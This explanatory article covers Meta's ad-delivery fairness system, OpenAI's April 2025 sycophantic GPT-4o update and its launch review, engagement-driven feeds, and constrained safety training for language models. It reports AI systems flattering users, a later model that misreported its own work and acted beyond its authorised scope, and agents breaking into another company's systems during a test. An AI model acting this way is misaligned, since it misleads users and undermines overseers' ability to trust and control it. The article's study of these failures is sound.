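Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta doesn't record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation that uses a person's surname and zip code. Suppose 40% of people with a user's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the user's zip code is home to 4 in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 100,000 of its white residents. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. Meta assigns a user to the most likely group,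 using a threshold of 50%.

Errors in inferring users' race can hide a disparity. If an ad reached only white users and the method misclassified a fifth of them as Black, the measured audience would be 20% Black.

Meta uses differential privacy to stop anyone from working out an individual's race from the counts. This method adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one person. VRS collects impressions in batches, adds noise to each batch's count for each group, and adds up the noisy counts. This makes the total less precise than if Meta added noise once at the end. With batches of 100 impressions and noise of about 10 per batch, the error is about 10% after one batch and 1% after a hundred, compared with 0.1% if the noise were added once to the final total.

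Imana and colleagues complain that Meta has published neither the batch size nor the strength of the privacy guarantee. They add the settlement's reviewer did not receive these figures either, although the reviewer's report refers to an agreement that defines the privacy parameters.

### Correcting the gap while an ad runs

VRS goes through the same steps each time a housing ad enters an auction:

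1. It looks up the user's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity. The model that produces the embedding learned to predict clicks, without inputs for sex or race.
2. It looks up which groups have so far received too many or too few of the ad's impressions.
3. A controller, which is a small neural network, takes both and decides whether to raise the bid. There is one controller for sex and one for race, and the bid goes up only if they agree.
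4. The software multiplies the bid part of the ad's value by a fixed number above 1 to raise it. Otherwise it leaves the value alone or, in another version, multiplies by a number below 1.
5. The auction proceeds as usual, and VRS updates its counts once another batch of impressions is complete.

In the landlord's example, the bid part is worth 2 cents for a woman and the quality score 1 cent. To beat a rival ad worth 3.5 cents, the ad needs a multiplier on its bid part above (3.5 − 1) / 2, or 1.25. Timmaraju and colleagues calculated this minimum for many past auctions and chose a multiplier that would lift a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time.

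The controllers learn by reinforcement learning on simulated auctions. The reward is +1 for an impression that goes to a group that has received too few and −1 for one that goes to a group that has received too many. For privacy, the training program receives only each batch's total reward, with noise added. It therefore trains the network to give each user a number so that the numbers in a batch add up to that total. Over many batches, the network learns which embeddings tend to belong to which group.

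The controllers never receive a user's sex or race, but they can work only if the embeddings carry information about both. Such indirect information can let a disparity persist, as in Amsterdam, but Meta uses it to reduce a disparity.

The correction responds to a measured violation, as the Lagrange multiplier does in constrained training, but it acts on a system already in use, so it can adapt when the audience or the competing ads change. However, VRS can correct a gap only after it appears. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and men receive 180 of an ad's first 300 impressions. If the ad stops there, the gap remains. To close the overall gap by the thousandth impression, women must receive 380 of the next 700, or 54%.

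Timmaraju and colleagues tested VRS in simulation and then for two weeks on Meta's live system. The table shows how much VRS reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Test | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, raising bids only | 84.1% | 50.8% |
| Simulation, raising and lowering bids | 92.3% | 67.7% |
| Live, raising bids only | 53.8% | 30.5% |
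| Live, raising and lowering bids | 76.4% | 54.0% |

Results were worse on the live system than in simulation, which the engineers attributed to the overhead of running VRS at full scale and to flaws in the simulation. The gap was also harder to close for race than for sex, which is unsurprising because race has four groups instead of two and Meta has to estimate it.

### The targets and the outside reviewer

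The settlement does not require every ad to stay within a limit. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below 10% or 5%. Every four months Meta had to report its coverage to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

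| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse had also confirmed compliance in its two previous reviews, which went back to September 2023.

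Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta had computed for each ad and got exactly the same figures. This rules out arithmetic mistakes in Meta's coverage calculation, but it is not evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse could not see records of individual users, so it created artificial data and ran Meta's process on them, which was a better test of the method.

One concern was that Meta measures the eligible audience from a sample, normally of about 6,000 users. In the artificial data, sampling lowered the measured coverage by at most 0.6 percentage points and almost never raised it, so it was unlikely to make a failing system pass. Guidehouse also found that privacy noise could make ads with few impressions look fairer than they were, and that some impressions were missing from the calculations. It estimated that the problems it found in the real data, even together,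 could not have overturned the result.

Guidehouse's justification of the sample size is less convincing. It treats 385 users as the minimum because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points, which is too wide to determine whether an ad's variance is below 5%. With 6,000 users the margin is about 1.3 points, so the usual samples are much more precise than the standard Guidehouse used to defend them.

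### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would break Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They tested these six ads separately for sex and race, with three audiences for each, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

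Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, with Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could then infer a user's race from where the ad was shown.

VRS did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was much smaller even without VRS, at below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

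The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of the ads with VRS switched on instead. This may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. However, the estimate of 42% Black was very close to the 43% they calculated separately from the number of voters in each group whom Meta could match to an account, so the finding seems sound.

VRS also reduced the ads' average reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. For the hair product, which Meta's software would otherwise show mostly to Black women, both groups in the comparison lost reach in four of six tests. Critics call this levelling down, a risk that the constraints on the census models also carried. The two ads in a pair went to different audiences, so they may have faced different competition, and short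 tests in one state are weak evidence of the exact cost nationally.

Imana and colleagues then split the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. A housing advertiser could not split its budget this way because the settlement bars targeting by race or sex, but Meta could do it on the advertiser's behalf. Sorting users openly by estimated race would raise legal and privacy questions that VRS partly avoids. Still, the result is good evidence that Meta's design caused the loss of reach and that fairness did not require it.

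Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where no court-ordered targets applied. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, slightly below the 60–65% without VRS. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the court-ordered targets mattered more than the technology.

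### Whether the target measures what the law protects

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. AJJCS's *Meta (formerly Facebook) Settles Fair Housing Complaint with DOJ* (2022) notes that the complaint alleged both disparate treatment (intentionally classifying people by a protected characteristic) and disparate impact (a practice that burdens one group more than others). The limits on targeting address disparate treatment, and VRS addresses one kind of disparate impact.

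Even for race, an ad can meet the 10% limit while excluding a whole group. If Black users make up 10% of an ad's eligible audience but receive none of its impressions, the other groups together receive 10 percentage points more than their eligible share. The variance is then ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, so the ad counts towards coverage at that limit. It would fail the 5% limit, but the targets allow about two in five ads to do so. The measure therefore protects large groups much better than small ones. Limiting each group's shortfall as a proportion of its eligible share would avoid this.

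Impressions are also only a proxy for the chance to learn about a home. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, this delivery has no variance. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, instead.

An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much toward coverage as one with a million. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company allowed to miss the limit on 19% of ads could exempt 78.9% of all impressions by choosing the largest campaigns as the exceptions. They do not claim that Meta did so. Reported coverage was higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions, whereas exempting large ads would tend to lower it, but the very largest campaigns could still have been exceptions.

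Meta's engineers argue that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because it does not depend on the ranking algorithm and Meta already restricts targeting. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation says housing ads have fixed age and gender settings and a minimum radius around a location. Using the eligible audience as the baseline also keeps ads relevant to the people who see them. The engineers add that experts disagree about what fairness should mean in an ad auction. Error rates like Amsterdam's would be hard to use here because nobody knows which users should have seen an ad for a flat.

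This is a fair defence of comparing delivery with eligibility, and the government agreed to the targets, but it is a weaker defence of using the eligible audience as the baseline, because advertisers can still upload lists of people to target, as Imana and colleagues did. If a landlord's list of past customers is mostly white, the eligible audience will be mostly white too, and VRS will steer delivery towards that mix.

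### After June 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. It probably expired on schedule, as there appears to be no public announcement of an early end or an extension. Meta does not appear to have said whether VRS is still running. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded on 9 July that Meta still required American housing advertisers to label their ads. The label previously activated VRS, but Meta also uses it to restrict targeting, so Meta could still require it even if VRS had ended.

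Public evidence of compliance stops long before the settlement ended. The Justice Department's case page lists no review after Guidehouse's fifth, which covered the period to August 2024 and was updated that December. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* page dates from January 2025. On the four-month schedule, five more reporting periods would have ended before the settlement did.

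In April 2026 HUD announced that it had withdrawn its 2024 guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital advertising, effective September 2025, according to Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026). The Act still applies to Meta and its advertisers. Researchers could check whether VRS still works by repeating the paired-ad experiment, which had a total advertising budget of $1,440.

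## A ChatGPT update that learned to flatter and passed its launch review

OpenAI had a rule against flattery in ChatGPT but set no numerical limit for it, whereas Meta had to keep its housing ads within numerical limits that an outside firm checked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Sycophancy here means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that broke this rule, after a launch review with mostly favourable results.

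### The update and its withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential.

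By Sunday the company had seen enough complaints to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, released in late March. That version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by restoring an older one.

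### How a new reward signal could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

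OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

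Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more firmly that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Neither account gives those weights or compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the thumbs data, which would be the best test. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible but unproven main cause.

An example with invented numbers shows how mixing rewards can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

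honest: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The totals are equal when 0.2 = 0.7*w*, so flattery wins once approval has more than about 29% of the weight.

| Answer | Total with 25% on approval | Total with 35% on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| Flattering | 0.600 | 0.640 |

This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery. Both signals are reasonable, and the honest answer has the same scores in both columns.

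The example also shows how changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose one change gives 15% of the weight to thumbs data, and another gives 15% to a different signal that favours flattery just as strongly. With either change alone, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one, by 0.655 to 0.56. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.61. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into one model, so this problem would first appear in the combined version.

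Real training seldom switches so sharply, partly because it usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty's strength. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the model gives the flattering answer 38% of the time when approval has 25% of the weight, and 71% of the time when it has 35%.

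### A minimum that does not move with the weights

Developers could instead require a minimum level of honesty. Suppose a separate test scores the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.3, and the minimum is 0.6. If every answer must meet the minimum, the flattering one fails no matter how much weight approval has.

A limit on the average is looser. The model could flatter half the time and still average 0.6, so the designers would have to decide how much flattery to accept. But that amount would no longer depend on the weight given to approval, because a Lagrange multiplier would adjust to compensate. When approval has 35% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.045, and a multiplier of 0.045 / 0.6, or 0.075, cancels this lead. If the team raised the weight to 60%, the lead would grow to 0.22 and the multiplier would rise to about 0.37.

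Researchers have trained language models with this kind of limit on harmful answers. A similar limit on flattery would need a test that can recognise flattery, and OpenAI's launch review did not include one.

### What the launch review tested

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
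| Expert spot checks | Staff who knew the Model Spec well talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it |

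Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many versions of the update down to those with the highest scores for intelligence and safety before trying them on users.

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested how the model responded to users who wanted help with a crime or an attack. Flattery can harm people who ask ordinary questions with no bad intentions, so a sycophantic model could pass these tests. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (made-up information) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

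OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. None of this work had become part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a suitable test in 2022.

The A/B tests, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one, came closest to checking the finished model's effect on users. But OpenAI compared the two versions partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to get approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have become more useful. The Society of Actuaries had the same problem when it judged health risk scores by how well they predicted cost.

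Averages can also hide rare harms. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and even a severe effect on all of them would barely change the group's average rating. The estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

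### Why the metrics outweighed the testers

The ChatGPT update had good test results, but some expert testers had doubts they couldn't quantify. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding in the review. Either way, OpenAI had warnings beyond its metrics.

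The user ratings from the A/B test were weak evidence against the testers' concern, because flattery could itself have raised them. The testers' impressions were not subject to that effect, so they deserved more weight. There is still a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. User ratings are evidence about what people want, a few experts can mistake their own taste for a fault, and a company that blocks every update somebody dislikes will release very little.

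The update also did well on commercial measures. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become important to the product team, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to return visits by saying that people come back to something useful. But people may also come back to something that flatters them, and the reason can't be determined from the number of visits.

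### What flattering chatbots do to users

Experiments since the update suggest that flattery changes people's judgement as well as their opinion of the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although the researchers had chosen only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong.

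The study's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of percentage-point differences, not a relative increase. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was apparently 48 points higher.

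Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a GPT-4o model from November 2024, according to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). OpenAI had not yet released the update, so the added thumbs signal cannot explain sycophancy in general and at most made an existing tendency worse.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference between people who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones.

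| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who had received critical replies were also more likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person (75% compared with 50%). These judgements did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies. They also did not differ significantly by whether participants were told that the reply came from a person or an AI system, so labelling replies as written by AI would probably offer little protection.

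Despite these effects, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more likely to expect to use it again. These results are direct evidence for the mechanism OpenAI proposed, since a reward signal built from such ratings would favour flattery.

The size of the harm is less certain. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare flattery with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right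 to feel justified. The researchers measured participants' intentions right after they read a reply or talked to a chatbot, and did not follow up to find out whether they made peace.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it could not have caused most of what happened that spring and summer.

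### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier because their software usually ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. One proposed remedy is to ask people what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people's answers differ from what Twitter's software selected.

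In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They were not randomly assigned to use one feed or the other, so the study measures reactions to individual tweets, not the effects of using a feed for months.

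Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the feed, the ranking also selected more tweets hostile to political opponents and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend longer on the platform, so it would have passed a test based on time spent.

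The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer of them came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the range of political views did not narrow. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might get different results.

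Asking people is therefore a better remedy for Twitter than for ChatGPT. A thumbs-up is already an explicit opinion, and participants in the flattery experiments rated the flattering replies higher when researchers asked them directly. People can tell when a political post irritates them and say they don't want it, but they find it harder to tell when an agreeable answer is misleading them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering chatbots as objective or honest. A rating collected weeks later, once people knew how the advice had turned out, might be more useful.

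Newer work on the same platform, now called X, suggests that the choice of engagement signal also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that X's ranking promoted.

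Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would have carried about two thirds of the total even if every other action had been a like. As in the ChatGPT example, a heavily weighted signal can dominate even when it poorly reflects what people value. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

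A product can limit harmful content without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

There are also reasons to expect chatbots to do less damage than social media. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI systems tend to draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion, while social media draws them to the fringes. AI companies' customers usually want accurate information, often for business, and hold the companies responsible for errors. This argument is good for factual questions but weaker for advice about a quarrel with a friend, because the customer can't easily tell that the advice was bad.

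### The promised changes and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. The fuller account a few days later added changes to the launch review:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
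- It would add tests for sycophancy and give expert spot checks more influence.
- It would sometimes offer a new version to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

There was some evidence of improvement after this. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. By that autumn, users could also choose a personality. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of corrections and additions in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a public report on the model's testing. This is more open than its handling of the April 2025 update, which it did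 not announce.

The commercial pressure remained in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal can still refuse to release a flattering model, but the goal gives it a reason to interpret doubtful results in the model's favor.

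The strongest evidence that the review had changed came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

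OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 poor results on deception helped stop the launch of a new model. The model had clear strengths that could have justified releasing it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

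This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about deception, but not that flattery alone would now stop a release. The sycophancy episode also may not have been the main reason. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI was under pressure to control its models better. By September it had also begun requiring GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them.

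Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse on scope. In a weighted total, a large enough improvement on laziness could have offset the decline on scope. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

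## Language models trained to be helpful within a safety limit

OpenAI's combined rewards for ChatGPT did not guarantee a minimum level of honesty or safety. Researchers at Peking University had already tried a different design in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), training a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Later work on safety limits for language models often starts from their method.

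Training a language model to be helpful within a safety limit is a form of constrained reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs have costs as well as rewards and the average cost must stay at or below a threshold. The mathematician Eitan Altman set out the theory in the 1990s.

### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

If someone asks a chatbot for help with a violent crime, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. People asked to give one overall ranking weigh these two qualities differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had 70 trained annotators label each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank the answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations and self-harm.

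Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). They still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. For each pair of answers, its loss is:

−ln σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.31 if the better answer scores one point higher than the worse one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

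The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C, in the same way, except that the more harmful answer should get the higher number. Rankings alone would not show where harm begins, so the cost model's loss has an extra term for each answer:

−ln σ(s × C(answer)), where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one

A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2 and 2.13 if its cost is −2. The loss pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so zero becomes a natural limit.

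### How the multiplier changes during training

Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem with a limit on every answer: maximise the average reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every possible answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ L

Here E means the average over prompts and answers, and L is the limit. Training raises (R − λC) / (1 + λ), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At λ = 1, helpfulness and harm have equal weight. At λ = 3, harm has three quarters of the weight. As in the census experiments, λ rises while the model violates the limit, but here each update multiplies it instead of adding to it:

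new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − L))

In the last round of training, α was 0.04, the limit L was −3 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were −1, it would exceed the limit by 2, and λ would rise to 1.08. If the average then fell to −5, λ would drop to 0.99. This form of update never makes λ negative.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest version and added the successful prompts to the training set. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In ratings based on human comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to expected win rates of about 89% and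 80% against the original.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 judged their improvements to be smaller than those of Safe RLHF. These results favour the multiplier, though only two of the weights lay between 0.5 and 5. On the Virginia census task, a well-chosen penalty had matched the constrained method.

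### When safe answers offset a harmful one

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. Ninety-nine have a cost of −1, and one extremely harmful answer has a cost of +50. The average cost is (−99 + 50) / 100, or −0.49, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero on average cost.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem, because the model could meet a limit of −1 by making its harmless answers more cautious. If their cost fell to −2, the average would be −1.48, even though the harmful answer had not changed.

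Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. They found this when they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The average cost was −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but 23% of individual answers had a cost above zero.

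### Limits on each answer

Peng and colleagues count only positive costs. Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer adds nothing to the total, however safe it is. In the example, the average becomes 50 / 100, or +0.5, and the model violates the limit. The average of max(C, 0) can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so requiring this average to be zero is equivalent to applying the limit to every answer, as Dai and colleagues originally wanted.

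In practice some answers will always exceed the limit. The weight on harm therefore keeps rising, and the researchers had to cap it. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
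| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, no safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO did better on every measure, and its average helpfulness score rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell. But the last column gives reason to be cautious about all such percentages, because GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, while the cost model rated over 90% of them within the limit. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4 mostly judged answers to a different set of prompts. Training also used the same cost model, so its ratings were likely to be favourable.

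### Limits on the worst answers

A less absolute approach is to limit the average cost of the worst answers. Finance uses the same measure under the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The developer chooses a fraction of outcomes, and CVaR is the average over the worst outcomes that make up that fraction. For the 100 answers in the example:

| Share of answers counted, starting with the worst | Average cost |
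|---|---|
| 1% | +50 |
| 5% | +9.2 |
| 10% | +4.1 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 100% | −0.49 |

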